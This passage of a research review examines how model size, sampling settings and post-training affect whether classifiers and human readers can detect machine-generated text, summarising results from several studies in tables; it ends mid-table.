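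Bakhtin and colleagues then fine-tuned the larger detector on OpenAI's GPT-2 dataset, which gives an independent check on how a drop in accuracy divides between harder text and wrong training data. The detector trained on the 124M model's output loses these percentage points when the generator changes to the 1.5B model:

| Sampling | Total drop | Harder text | Wrong training data |
|---|---|---|---|
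| Temperature 1 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Top-k | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.8 |

At temperature 1, nearly all of the drop is an accuracy gap. The same was true of OpenAI's results for nucleus samples, though the gap here is less than half as large. With top-k sampling, the two causes contribute about equally. RoBERTa lost less than a point in OpenAI's matched top-k tests, so the 4.1 points here probably reflect a weakness of this detector, which processed each document in blocks of 160 tokens and averaged the results.

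A version of the detector not trained on GPT-2's output showed the same trend on top-k text, where its accuracy fell from 93% on the 124M model to 88%, 84% and 79% on the larger ones. On temperature-1 text, its accuracy ranged from 55% to 66% with no consistent relationship to model size. The detector was trained only on top-k samples, and this mismatch in sampling method probably hid any effect of size.

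### Generators from 124 million to 70 billion parameters

*From Text to Source* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2023) is the widest test of size. The researchers selected 55 models as generators, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Meta's OPT and LLaMA, EleutherAI's Pythia, BLOOM and Cerebras-GPT. The OPT models alone range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Each generator continued the first ten words of documents from OpenWebText, up to 256 tokens. The researchers trained a separate detector for each generator by fine-tuning DeBERTa, a model of the same general kind as RoBERTa, on 800 of the generator's texts and 800 human texts. They tested each detector on every other generator's text, with 200 machine and 200 human texts per test, and averaged the AUCs over five training runs.

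The AUC fell as the tested generator grew, and detectors trained on small models did worst on large ones. Training on a very large model improved detection of other very large models but somewhat reduced accuracy on small ones. These results agree with OpenAI's matrix. AUC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, so the fall means these detectors got worse at ranking machine texts above human ones.

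Antoun and colleagues also trained a classifier to name the source of a text from 44 options, including "human". Its F1 score, which combines the share of each source's texts it found with the share of its answers that were right, was 17.7%, compared with about 2% for random guessing. It mostly confused neighbouring sizes of the same family. Human text was the easiest to recognise, and the few errors involving it were mainly with models of 30 billion parameters or more. The largest models' text was therefore closest to human writing in this test too, even though the classifier had trained on examples from every size.

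With only 200 texts of each kind, an AUC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.016, so a difference between two neighbouring models could easily be chance. Averaging over training runs doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from which texts were sampled. A trend across dozens of models is unlikely to be chance.

A more serious limit on how far the results apply to ordinary use is that the experiment used only one combination of decoding settings. It combined top-k sampling at k = 10 and nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 with beam search and typical sampling. Beam search follows several candidate continuations at once and prefers the most probable, while typical sampling drops tokens that are much more or much less surprising than average under the model's predictions. Such settings leave traces at every model size and should make all the generators easier to detect. Dubois and colleagues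 tested 37 sampling settings but only one generator, with 3 billion parameters, so neither experiment shows how size and sampling interact in newer models.

Filtering probably weakened the trend. Antoun and colleagues discarded texts that were very short or repetitive, and they dropped four small models, including the 70M Pythia, because they produced too few acceptable texts. The study therefore used only the better output of the remaining small models, which had at least 124 million parameters. Without the filter, their text would presumably have been even easier to detect.

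Differences between families were modest. Text from GPT-2 and LLaMA was slightly harder to detect than text from other models of similar size, which Antoun and colleagues attribute to better language modelling. GPT-2's text may also have been harder to detect because the human texts came from OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training data, which gave GPT-2 an advantage in resembling them. The researchers found no clear pattern in how detectors transferred between families, and suggest this is because most of the families were trained on overlapping data. The novels and news articles used by Bakhtin and colleagues had much less in common.

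The ranking of the detectors changed in a further test, which used machine text written to imitate an academic, teaching or encyclopaedic style. All of them did much worse, and the top five, with F1 scores between 72% and 80%, had mostly been trained on text from smaller models, chiefly from the BLOOM family. Training a detector on text from the largest available generator therefore does not guarantee that it will work on an unfamiliar style.

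### When the smaller model gives the better detector

*On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers used 13 generators: GPT-1, the four sizes of GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4, three sizes of GPT-Neo, GPT-J and two sizes of LLaMA. Each generator continued the first 20 tokens of human texts, using nucleus sampling at p = 0.96, and the researchers cut the results to about 120 tokens. They fine-tuned ELECTRA, another relative of BERT, separately for each generator and kind of text, using 4,000 human and 4,000 machine texts each time.

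Their measure is the accuracy gap defined earlier, given below in percentage points. A negative gap means that the detector trained on the other model did better than the one trained on the right model.

| Smaller and larger model | News: trained on smaller, tested on larger | News: reverse | Reviews: trained on smaller, tested on larger | Reviews: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 774M and 1.5B | −4.40 | 4.94 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
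| GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B | 0.04 | 2.16 | −2.31 | 3.41 |
| LLaMA 7B and 13B | −1.11 | 1.18 | −1.50 | 1.47 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 3.64 | 5.46 | 1.47 | 5.48 |

In every row, training on the smaller model and testing on the larger works better than the reverse. Pu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model makes similar mistakes to the larger one but a wider range of them, so a detector trained on its text also works on the larger model's. The same premise can explain the opposite result in OpenAI's matrix, if the detector relies on mistakes that only the smaller model makes. Which of these happens probably depends on how many mistakes the two models share.

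The GPT-2 figures for news may show only that the detector trained on the 774M model's text was better overall. It beat the other detector by similar margins on both models' text, 4.40 points for the 1.5B model and 4.94 points for the 774M model. The same pattern appears for LLaMA on news and reviews and for GPT-Neo on reviews. Better training examples could cause this, as could an unlucky training run for the other detector. Both detectors classified the same human texts, so one that wrongly flagged more of them would lose the same number of points on either generator. Pu and colleagues checked their results by resampling the test texts, which cannot reveal luck in training.

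The negative gaps compare two detectors on the same text. They don't measure how matched accuracy changes from one generator to the next, so they aren't evidence that larger models' text is easier to detect. The asymmetry also appeared only on news and reviews, not on Wikipedia articles, the third kind of text in the study.

### Leaving out a size or a whole family

The second experiment by Pu and colleagues has a clearer result. They trained one detector on text from all 13 generators, then left some of them out and measured the accuracy on each generator again, in percent:

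| Machine text in training | GPT-4, news | GPT-4, reviews | LLaMA 13B, news | LLaMA 13B, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 generators | 88.2 | 94.4 | 84.5 | 94.0 |
| Without GPT-4, LLaMA 13B, GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-2 1.5B | 85.9 | 94.4 | 83.6 | 92.7 |
| Without GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 42.7 | 62.8 | 83.5 | 93.5 |
| Without both LLaMA models | 93.2 | 94.4 | 80.8 | 89.8 |

Leaving the largest version in each family out of the training data lowered the detector's accuracy on GPT-4 and LLaMA 13B text by at most 2.3 points. Leaving out both GPT-3 and GPT-4 lowered its accuracy on GPT-4's news articles by 45.5 points, to 42.7%. Because the test was balanced, this means the detector flagged human articles more often than GPT-4's, by almost 15 percentage points. Someone without access to GPT-4 could have trained a detector nearly as well on GPT-3 samples, but samples from eleven other models, including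 a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, were useless.

This can't be a general rule about families, because a detector that had never seen either LLaMA model still scored 80.8% on news by the larger one. OpenAI had also trained both GPT-4 and the GPT-3 version used, text-davinci-003, to follow instructions, whereas the other eleven models were base models. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is not strictly a larger version of GPT-3.

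The choice of detector may have made the collapse worse. *M4* (2023), a study of detection across generators and languages, used Wikipedia text to test detectors trained on ChatGPT's output against text by davinci, a GPT-3 model. RoBERTa's accuracy was 97.4%, and that of ELECTRA-large, which Pu and colleagues also used, was 59.2%. When trained on davinci's own text, they scored 99.3% and 95.6%, so training on ChatGPT's output instead lowered accuracy by about 2 points for RoBERTa and 36 for ELECTRA. Pu and colleagues confirmed their main pattern with a second detector, ALBERT, but the 42.7% comes from ELECTRA alone.

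They also found that combining detectors worked much less well than combining their training data. A majority vote among 13 detectors, each trained on one generator, scored 50.6% on GPT-4's news articles, compared with 88.2% for a single detector trained on all 13. Presumably, most of the individual detectors classified GPT-4's text as human-written and outvoted the few that were right.

### Neighbouring sizes and twelvefold jumps

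Much of the conflict between the two 2023 studies comes from how much the models they compare differ in size. In each of Pu and colleagues' three pairs with known sizes, the larger model has about twice as many parameters as the smaller. Antoun and colleagues' trend covers a more than 500-fold range in parameter count. By the scaling formula in the previous section, doubling the parameter count lowers the part of the loss due to limited model size by 21%, while going from the 124M to the 1.5B GPT-2 lowers it by 57%.

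OpenAI's matrix contains both patterns. Between the 774M and 1.5B models, the accuracy gap was 0.3 points for the detector trained on the 774M model and 1.3 points for the one trained on the 1.5B model, the same direction as in Pu and colleagues' results. Between the 124M and 1.5B models, a twelvefold difference in size, the gap was 16.7 points for the detector trained on the smaller model and 2.4 points for the one trained on the larger. Antoun and colleagues' source classifier mostly confused neighbouring sizes, which is further evidence that a model's text closely resembles that of the next size up. A detector trained on one size should therefore still work when the next size is released, but gradually fail as the generators keep growing.

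The other differences between the studies probably matter less, and some should have made the size effect harder to detect. Pu and colleagues' texts were about 120 tokens long, half of Antoun and colleagues' limit and less than a quarter of OpenAI's 510 tokens. Short texts make every detector less accurate and small differences harder to measure. With 500 human and 500 machine texts per test, an accuracy of 94% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so several of the gaps in the first table could be due to chance.

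Their sampling setting, p = 0.96, is within the range of roughly 0.94 to 0.98 that Zellers and colleagues found hardest for detectors. Antoun and colleagues truncated more heavily, which left traces in the text that detectors could use regardless of model size. The AUC still fell as the models grew, which makes the trend more convincing, though it might have fallen more steeply with lighter truncation.

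### Comparisons across families

AuTexTification, a 2023 competition for detectors in English and Spanish co-organised by Areg Sarvazyan, varied model family and size separately. According to Antoun and colleagues, the machine texts came from three sizes of BLOOM, between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and three sizes of GPT-3, up to 175 billion. Sarvazyan (2023), in *Machine-Generated Text Detection and Attribution*, covers both detecting machine text and tracing it to a specific model. A paper Sarvazyan wrote with three colleagues that year has its conclusion in its title, *Supervised Machine-Generated Text Detectors: Family and Scale Matters*. The two families are very unequal tests of size. The BLOOM models differ by a factor of only about four, so we would expect detectors to transfer well between them even if larger differences in size mattered a great deal.

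*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) found no clear correlation between parameter count and detectability across six generators and 1,062 combinations of model, dataset, sampling settings and classifier. With one of the classifiers, the mean AUC was 0.980 for both the 1.5B GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, which has almost five times as many parameters. Llama-3.1 was the easiest to detect at 0.993, and Falcon 2 the hardest at 0.945. The six models also differ in training data and design, and the result shows that parameter count is a poor guide to which of two unrelated models will be harder to detect. It doesn't contradict a trend within families, because the study includes only one model from each.

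A detector's training data can reverse the trend. *LLMTrace* (2025) is a collection of texts for finding the machine-written passages in a document. Two detectors had F1 scores of only 0.48 and 0.45 on text from generators of up to 8 billion parameters, but 0.86 and 0.70 on text from generators above 30 billion with public weights. The smaller generators were mostly models that were rare in the detectors' training data, so unfamiliarity is a much likelier cause than size. There were also only 32 texts from these smaller generators.

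Detectors also don't always transfer between models from the same company. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports good transfer among several of OpenAI's models, but not between them and GPT-5 or o4-mini. Detectors trained on either of those two worked well on the other and poorly on the rest. Training on essays from all the models together gave good results on each. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so size could play some part, but the good transfer between GPT-5 and a "mini" model suggests that how the company trained them matters more.

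*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) comes closest to a controlled size comparison among newer models. It tests a zero-shot detector on eight generators, including two pairs from the same family. With Falcon-7B as the scorer, the detector had an AUC of 0.977 on text from Qwen2.5-7B and 0.950 on text from Qwen2.5-72B. The larger model's text was harder to detect, as expected, but the difference is small for a tenfold increase in size. There were only about 250 machine texts per generator, and each generator answered different prompts, so chance could account for much of the difference.

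In the other pair, the larger model's texts were easier to detect, and by a much wider margin. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 37% of the texts from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 86% of those from GPT-OSS-120B. The average difference in score between machine and human texts was 1.52 for the 20B model and 3.43 for the 120B model. A rival detector caught 60% of the 20B model's texts at the same false positive rate, so the low detection rate for that model was partly due to the method. Both GPT-OSS models are assistants with extensive post-training, and the comparison does not separate the effect of that training from the effect of size.

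## Human readers and model size

People also find text from larger models harder to recognise. In a 2020 test with eight sizes of model, ordinary readers' accuracy fell from 76% on the smallest to 52% on the largest, barely better than guessing. OpenAI had considered reader surveys when it decided whether to release the 1.5B GPT-2, but those surveys measured whether people believed a story, not whether they could tell if a person or a model wrote it.

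### The Cornell credibility surveys

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch ran the surveys. For the first, they gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article about the US seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. They picked the three or four most readable of each model's 20 continuations. Each respondent read one story and rated its credibility. Solaiman and colleagues report that readers found the 355M model's stories credible about 66% of the time, compared with around 75% for the 774M and 1.5B models. The higher figure was statistically similar to the real article's, and one 774M story scored higher than the original.

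With so few stories per model, the nine-point difference may reflect the choice of stories as much as model size. In a follow-up without hand-picking, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the article's first sentence, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each on a four-point scale. Kreps and McCain added up the ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

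The mean scores were 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model. Each step roughly doubles the parameter count, but only the step from 355M to 774M made a statistically significant difference. The full range is also narrow, at 0.84 points, or about 0.28 points per question. Accuracy ratings varied more with model size than ratings on the other two questions. But believability mattered more to readers than accuracy, and they often explained away the errors they noticed.

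*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), the journal article on this research, concludes that people are largely unable to tell AI text from human text. Credibility ratings are indirect evidence for this, because someone can recognise a machine's writing and still believe the story, or doubt a true story by a journalist. In figures OpenAI published in August 2019, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones. If those readers had labelled every article they found credible as human-written and the rest as machine-written, they would have been right about 83% of the real articles and 28% of the generated ones, or 55.5% of an evenly split set.

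Readers in the follow-up also had little reason to suspect that a machine had written their story. Some called it fake news, but nobody suggested that it had no human author.

A story can be rated credible despite obvious mistakes. In the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, the researchers describe rejecting stories with obvious errors, such as one in which a congressman chaired a committee that doesn't exist and another that explained "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Yet both errors appear in the stories from the 355M model that the appendix prints as the ones people read.

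### The last step and the release of the 1.5B model

The August figures had made OpenAI more cautious about releasing language models. In November, OpenAI wrote that the follow-up made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model", because the gain in credibility over the 774M model seemed low. These reactions are compatible because the August comparison set GPT-2 against real journalism, while the November one set the 1.5B model against the 774M model, which anyone could already download. The November comparison is the relevant one for estimating the extra harm from one more release.

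The evidence that the 1.5B model added little harm is fairly weak. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points, the averages of two groups of 200 readers would have to differ by about 0.4 points to be statistically significant, so a real difference of 0.19 could easily have gone undetected. Averages also matter less to a propagandist who can generate many stories and publish only the best. Of the 200 readers for each model, 19 gave their 1.5B story full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. The larger model's best stories may therefore be better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

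### Readers' accuracy from 125 million to 175 billion parameters

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, asked readers directly about authorship. Eight models wrote news articles of about 200 words to go with 25 real headlines. For each model, the researchers recruited about 80 people in the US, who judged 25 articles each, roughly half of them human-written. The accuracies leave out "I don't know" answers:

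| Generator's parameters | Readers' accuracy (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 76 | 72–80 |
| 350M | 61 | 58–65 |
| 760M | 68 | 64–72 |
| 1.3B | 62 | 59–65 |
| 2.7B | 62 | 58–65 |
| 6.7B | 60 | 56–63 |
| 13B | 55 | 52–58 |
| 175B | 52 | 49–54 |

Accuracy falls by 24 points as model size increases 1,400-fold, or about 2.3 points per doubling. The fall is uneven. Readers did better on the 760M model than on the 350M one, and about equally well on the 350M and 6.7B models, although the latter is 19 times larger. Carelessness doesn't explain the low scores, since readers spent more time on the larger models' articles and scored 86% on articles from a deliberately bad model.

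Accuracy also varied widely between articles around the 52% average. Readers answered correctly 12% of the time for GPT-3's most convincing article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, and 61% of the time for its least convincing.

Longer articles didn't improve readers' accuracy, which was again 52% on the 175B model's text in a second test with articles of about 500 words. Classifiers usually improve with longer text, so these articles probably contained more evidence that the readers didn't use.

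*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark et al., 2021) compared the 1.5B GPT-2 with the 175B GPT-3 on three kinds of text. Each of 780 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged five passages of 100 words or slightly more. Accuracy was 57.9% for people shown GPT-2's text and 49.9% for those shown GPT-3's. The largest drop was on stories, from 62% to 48%. GPT-3 had far more training data as well as more parameters, so this comparison isolates the effect of size less well than the one within the GPT-3 family.

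The readers' explanations suggest that many relied on the wrong cues. In a sample of 150 comments on the GPT-3 test, readers mentioned form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as content. They cited spelling and grammar mistakes as signs of both human and machine authorship. Many underestimated what the models could do, and about two-thirds of all guesses were "human".

Elizabeth Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training. The most effective, three practice passages with the answers explained, raised accuracy to 55%. It also doubled the share of comments about content, so people can change what they look for without getting much better at the task.

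### Text that fools people but not classifiers

The sampling method can make text harder for people and easier for software at the same time. Ippolito and colleagues tested this with the 774M GPT-2 and passages of 192 tokens. Mechanical Turk workers scored around 50%, so the researchers turned to university students and first went through ten examples with them as a group. The students averaged 71.4%, and the best of them reached 85% or more. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of a fine-tuned BERT classifier:

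| Sampling method | BERT | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88 | 64 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 81 | 77 |
| Temperature 1 | 79 | 71 |

Top-k text was the easiest for BERT to detect and the hardest for the students. People notice an odd word or a contradiction, and a single improbable token can cause either. Top-k sampling prevents many such mistakes, but it overuses common words, which a classifier can measure over a whole passage but a reader hardly notices.

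A larger generator makes text harder for both human readers and classifiers to identify, but human accuracy falls to chance much sooner. A classifier may therefore still easily identify text that readers no longer can. Untrained readers scored 58% on the 1.5B GPT-2 in Elizabeth Clark's test, while OpenAI's RoBERTa detector scored 96% on nucleus samples from the same model. The texts and sampling settings differed, but the 38-point gap is too large for those differences alone to explain.

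### Colouring words by probability

Software can also show readers the patterns they miss. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) introduced a tool that runs a language model over a text and colours each word by its rank among the model's predictions. Words in the top 10 are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red, and all others purple. Human writing usually contains more red and purple than generated text. The public version could use the smallest GPT-2 for scoring, and in one passage by the 1.5B model it coloured almost every word green or yellow and none purple.

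The researchers tested the tool on 35 students in a course on language processing. Each student judged five texts without colours and five with them, and had 90 seconds to do so. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%.

The improvement is large, but a student who called every text fake would have scored 60%, because only two of every five texts were human-written. Of the other three, two came from GPT-2 and one from Heliograf, the Washington Post's system for routine news reports. The coloured round always came second, after a short tutorial, so practice may account for part of the gain.

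The tool depends on generators favouring probable words, as they did in this test, where the temperature was 0.7. At temperature 1, much of the contrast would disappear. The results also depend on the choice of human texts. Gehrmann and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.87 for a classifier based on the four colours, using children's books, news articles and scientific abstracts as the human texts. When Ippolito and colleagues used web pages like those GPT-2 had trained on, a similar classifier scored between 0.52 and 0.56. That is surprisingly low for top-k text, which should contain no words outside the generator's top 40, and their grouping of the ranks may be part of the reason. Replacing the four groups with 50 equal ones, each about 1,000 ranks wide, raised the score for top-k text to 0.76.

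### Readers who often use chatbots

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on news by six language models. The participants could not reliably tell it from human writing, even when the model had only 7 billion parameters. Readers in the earlier GPT-3 test were 60% accurate on a model of about that size, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to how human a model's text seems.

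Practice makes a big difference, however. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, had people judge 300 nonfiction articles, half of them written by models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Four people who rarely or never used such models for writing caught 57% of the machine articles in the first batch, but wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. Five people who often used them for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%, without training or feedback. The researchers found the first of these five by chance and recruited the other four, who also did well, for their similar experience.

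These five went on to judge all 300 articles. The table gives the percentage of machine articles they caught:

| Generator | Average of the five | Weakest reader | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 87 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94 | 80 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95 | 87 | 100 |
| o1-pro | 79 | 17 | 97 |
| o1-pro, told how to avoid detection | 74 | 0 | 100 |

The majority vote misclassified one of the 300 articles. It flagged none of the 150 human articles, though the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. Individual readers were less reliable. One took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. That reader accounts for most of the drop in the average detection rate on o1-pro's articles. The other four still caught 95% of them, or 93% when the model had instructions based on the readers' own lists of clues.

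Given this result, the 52% for GPT-3 reflects what people with little experience of such text could do in 2020, not a limit on what readers can learn to notice.

This doesn't mean that practised readers would have caught GPT-3's articles nearly as often. The five relied most on stock vocabulary and formulaic sentences, which are typical of chatbots after post-training, and the GPT-3 models of 2020 were base models. The students who reached 85% on GPT-2's text after only ten examples are better evidence for base models. Brown and colleagues recruited from the general public, so their test didn't measure how well practised readers would have done on a model 200 times larger.

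## Instruction tuning and the size trend

The stock phrases that experienced readers use to recognise chatbots come mostly from post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. GPT-2 had no post-training. The argument that larger models are harder to detect is based on pretraining, which brings a model's output closer to human writing as the model grows. Post-training has a different aim and can make the output less like human writing again, and this effect does not necessarily shrink as models grow.

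### What each kind of training rewards

Pretraining lowers a model's KL divergence from human writing. A perfect base model, sampled at temperature 1, would therefore write just as people do, including their clumsy sentences and spelling mistakes.

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers that someone has selected for their quality. Many developers then train on preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer y a score r(y) that predicts their choices:

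probability that raters prefer A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

An answer that scores 2 points higher should win 88% of comparisons. The developer then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, the best possible result is

q(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

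Here p is the starting model's distribution, q is the new one, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of people who answer a certain question end with a summary, and that a summary adds 2 points to the reward. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a summary by e⁴, or about 55, so 74% of the model's answers will have one. A detector that checks only for a summary would be right 85% of the time on a set split evenly between human and model answers. The calculation already assumes that the base model matched human answers perfectly, so a larger base model would not lower the detector's accuracy.

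Real training only approximates this formula, and instruction tuning alone uses no reward model. But in both cases the target is a selection of good answers, which is narrower than the range of what people write. The gap between an assistant's text and human text therefore has two sources, the base model's errors and the shift from post-training. Only the errors necessarily shrink as models grow.

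### Base models and commercial detectors

The clearest sign of this shift comes from two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, took 256 human-written passages, such as news articles, book summaries and scientific abstracts, and cut each to its first sentence. A base model and its instruction-tuned version each wrote one continuation per opening. The researchers submitted only the generated part to the detectors, which return a probability that the author is human. The averages for Llama-3-8B, in percent, were:

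| Detector | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 96.7 | 30.3 |
| Pangram | 98.8 | 17.1 |

The two versions have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining, so neither size nor pretraining can explain the difference. Xu and colleagues found similar gaps with Qwen3-8B and with openings written by AI, although human-written openings made the continuations look slightly more human. The figures are average probabilities, so 17.1% does not mean that Pangram classified 17.1% of the texts as human. Continuing someone else's sentence is an unusual task for an assistant, which may be why its scores are not closer to zero.

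*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, with eight pairs of models and five kinds of text. It used longer openings, of 75 to 100 tokens, and kept only continuations within 20% of the human original's length. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

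Two features of the design probably widen these gaps. First, the researchers discarded degenerate base-model text and had another language model help select the better continuations, which lowers the base models' detection rate if detectors would have flagged the rejected text. Second, base models received the opening as plain text, while post-trained models were asked to write, say, a news article on a given subject that began with certain words. When Anand and colleagues gave both versions the same plain text, the post-trained version's detection rate was still higher, by 90 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B, 51 for Llama-3.1-8B and 31 for Qwen2.5-7B. So post-training itself has a large effect on detection, but how large depends on the model and on how people use it.

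Further training can also remove the style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that Pangram flagged 97% of texts from prompted models but only 3% of texts from models fine-tuned on books.

### Overlap with human writing

Detection rates depend on what each detector has learned, so Anand and colleagues also compared the texts directly with a collection of about 600 billion tokens of mostly human writing from before 2023. For every word in a text, they found the longest run of words starting there that appears verbatim somewhere in the collection. The table gives the average length of these runs, in words:

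| Kind of text | Human | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Fiction | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| News | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |

The order is the same in every row. The human column is hard to interpret because the collection includes some of the sources of the human test texts, such as the essay site and the archive of abstracts, and a text that is in the collection will match it at length. The comparison between base and post-trained models is more informative. It shows a clear drop for abstracts, fiction and news but only a small one for opinion pieces.

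A short match doesn't make a text unnatural, and a model that reproduced its training data would score very well on this measure. Still, the result shows a shift in the same direction as the detectors' results, and it doesn't rely on labelled examples of AI writing.

Post-trained text also tends to be more predictable. Basani and Chen (2025) used GPT-2 to measure how surprising each token was in 200 essays by GPT-4 Turbo and 200 by people, in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*. The machine essays were less surprising on average, and the level of surprise varied less from token to token. They attribute this to language models being built to maximise likelihood. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2's own temperature-1 samples were less probable than human text. Post-training or truncated sampling seems a more likely cause.

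### The 2019 transfer problem again

Commercial detectors may miss text from modern base models because their developers trained them on something else, just as OpenAI's top-k detectors missed nearly all temperature-1 text in 2019. The commercial detectors' scores therefore don't show that such text is nearly indistinguishable from human writing.

Basani and Chen ran a test that comes closer to matched detection. Their detector, DivEye, uses GPT-2 to measure how surprising each token is. It then calculates nine statistics, such as the variance and how abruptly surprise rises and falls, and passes them to a classifier based on decision trees. They collected texts from eight variants of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies from each stage of training, at various temperatures and nucleus settings. They trained one DivEye classifier on three-quarters of the data from all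 eight variants, along with human text, and tested it on the rest.

The classifier scored 97.33% on text from the base model. It scored 100% on text from variants trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferred answers without a separate reward model, and from variants trained to reason at length. The dataset had only 600 texts, and four errors in 150 texts would give a score of 97.33%, so the difference between base and post-trained text may be chance. The high score on base text matters more, because it shows that this base model's output differed detectably from the human texts in the test and that a simple classifier could find the differences once it had examples.

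The two kinds of result can't be subtracted to give an accuracy gap, because the generators, texts and sampling settings differ. Low temperatures, for example, may have made some of the OLMo texts easy to catch. The commercial detectors may also have failed because of strict thresholds. A company that wants very few false accusations will set a strict threshold, and base-model text might fall below it while still scoring higher than most human text. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Anand and colleagues retrained the commercial detectors on base-model text, which would show directly how much of the failure is a transfer problem.

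Antoun and colleagues did vary the training data. Besides the base models in their test of size, they used chat models such as Vicuna, Falcon-Instruct and LLaMA-2-Chat. They asked each chat model for "the best continuation" of the first ten words of a web page. Detectors trained on the chat models' output did poorly on text from base models and better on text from other chat models, while detectors trained on base models' output worked fairly well on both.

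This resembles the asymmetry between large and small GPT-2 models. A detector trained on chat output can rely on the assistant style, which base models lack, whereas one trained on base output has to use fainter signs that chat models apparently share. Some of those signs may come from the sampling. Antoun and colleagues used the same heavily truncated sampling for all their texts, so a detector could learn its traces from a base model and find them again in a chat model.

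Other evidence suggests that detectors transfer less reliably from base to post-trained models than Antoun and colleagues' result implies. Pu and colleagues' detector failed on GPT-4's news articles when all the machine text in its training data came from base models. In *ReMoDetect*, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) tested OpenAI's original GPT-2 detector on newer models, using news, stories and answers to biomedical questions. The detector's AUC averaged 0.75 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.57 on GPT-4. Most of the chat models in Antoun and colleagues' experiment were fine-tuned versions of base models in the same experiment, which may have made transfer unusually easy.

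A detector trained on chat output can fail on other chat output too. Lee and colleagues tested a detector that its developers had trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions. Its AUC was 0.998 on ChatGPT's answers and 0.967 on Claude 3 Opus's answers to questions from the same collection. On stories by Claude 3 Opus, it fell to 0.241, far worse than guessing. Changing the genre lowered the AUC much more than changing the model did.

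### Using a reward model as a detector

If post-training pushes a model towards answers with a high reward, its text should score higher on a reward model than human text does. Lee and colleagues tested this with a public reward model of about 500 million parameters that had not been trained for detection. On stories by GPT-4, its score had an AUC of 0.93, better than a plain probability threshold (0.86) but below Fast-DetectGPT (0.96). Averaged over all three kinds of text, its AUC was 0.79. The separation was weakest on the biomedical answers, perhaps because post-training covers expert writing less thoroughly than essays and stories.

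Their detector, ReMoDetect, is a further-trained version of this reward model. The training raises its scores for ChatGPT's answers further above those for human answers to the same questions, and teaches it to give intermediate scores to human answers that Llama 3 had partly rephrased. The training also penalises changes to its scores on some of the original preference data, so that it retains what it learned about preferences. The average AUC on GPT-4's text rose to 0.98, and the share of GPT-4's texts caught at a false positive rate of 1% rose from 17% to 77%. The training examples included no GPT-4 output, so the detector must have learned something that GPT-4's and ChatGPT's texts have in common.

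This suggests that stronger preference training should make a model easier to detect. In the formula above, a smaller β shifts the output further from the starting model. The closest comparison that Lee and colleagues offer is between Microsoft's Phi-3 models, which had DPO after instruction tuning, and a version of OLMo-7B with instruction tuning alone. The AUCs below are averages over the three kinds of text:

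| Detector | Phi-3 mini (3.8B) | Phi-3 small (7B) | Phi-3 medium (14B) | OLMo-7B, instruction tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
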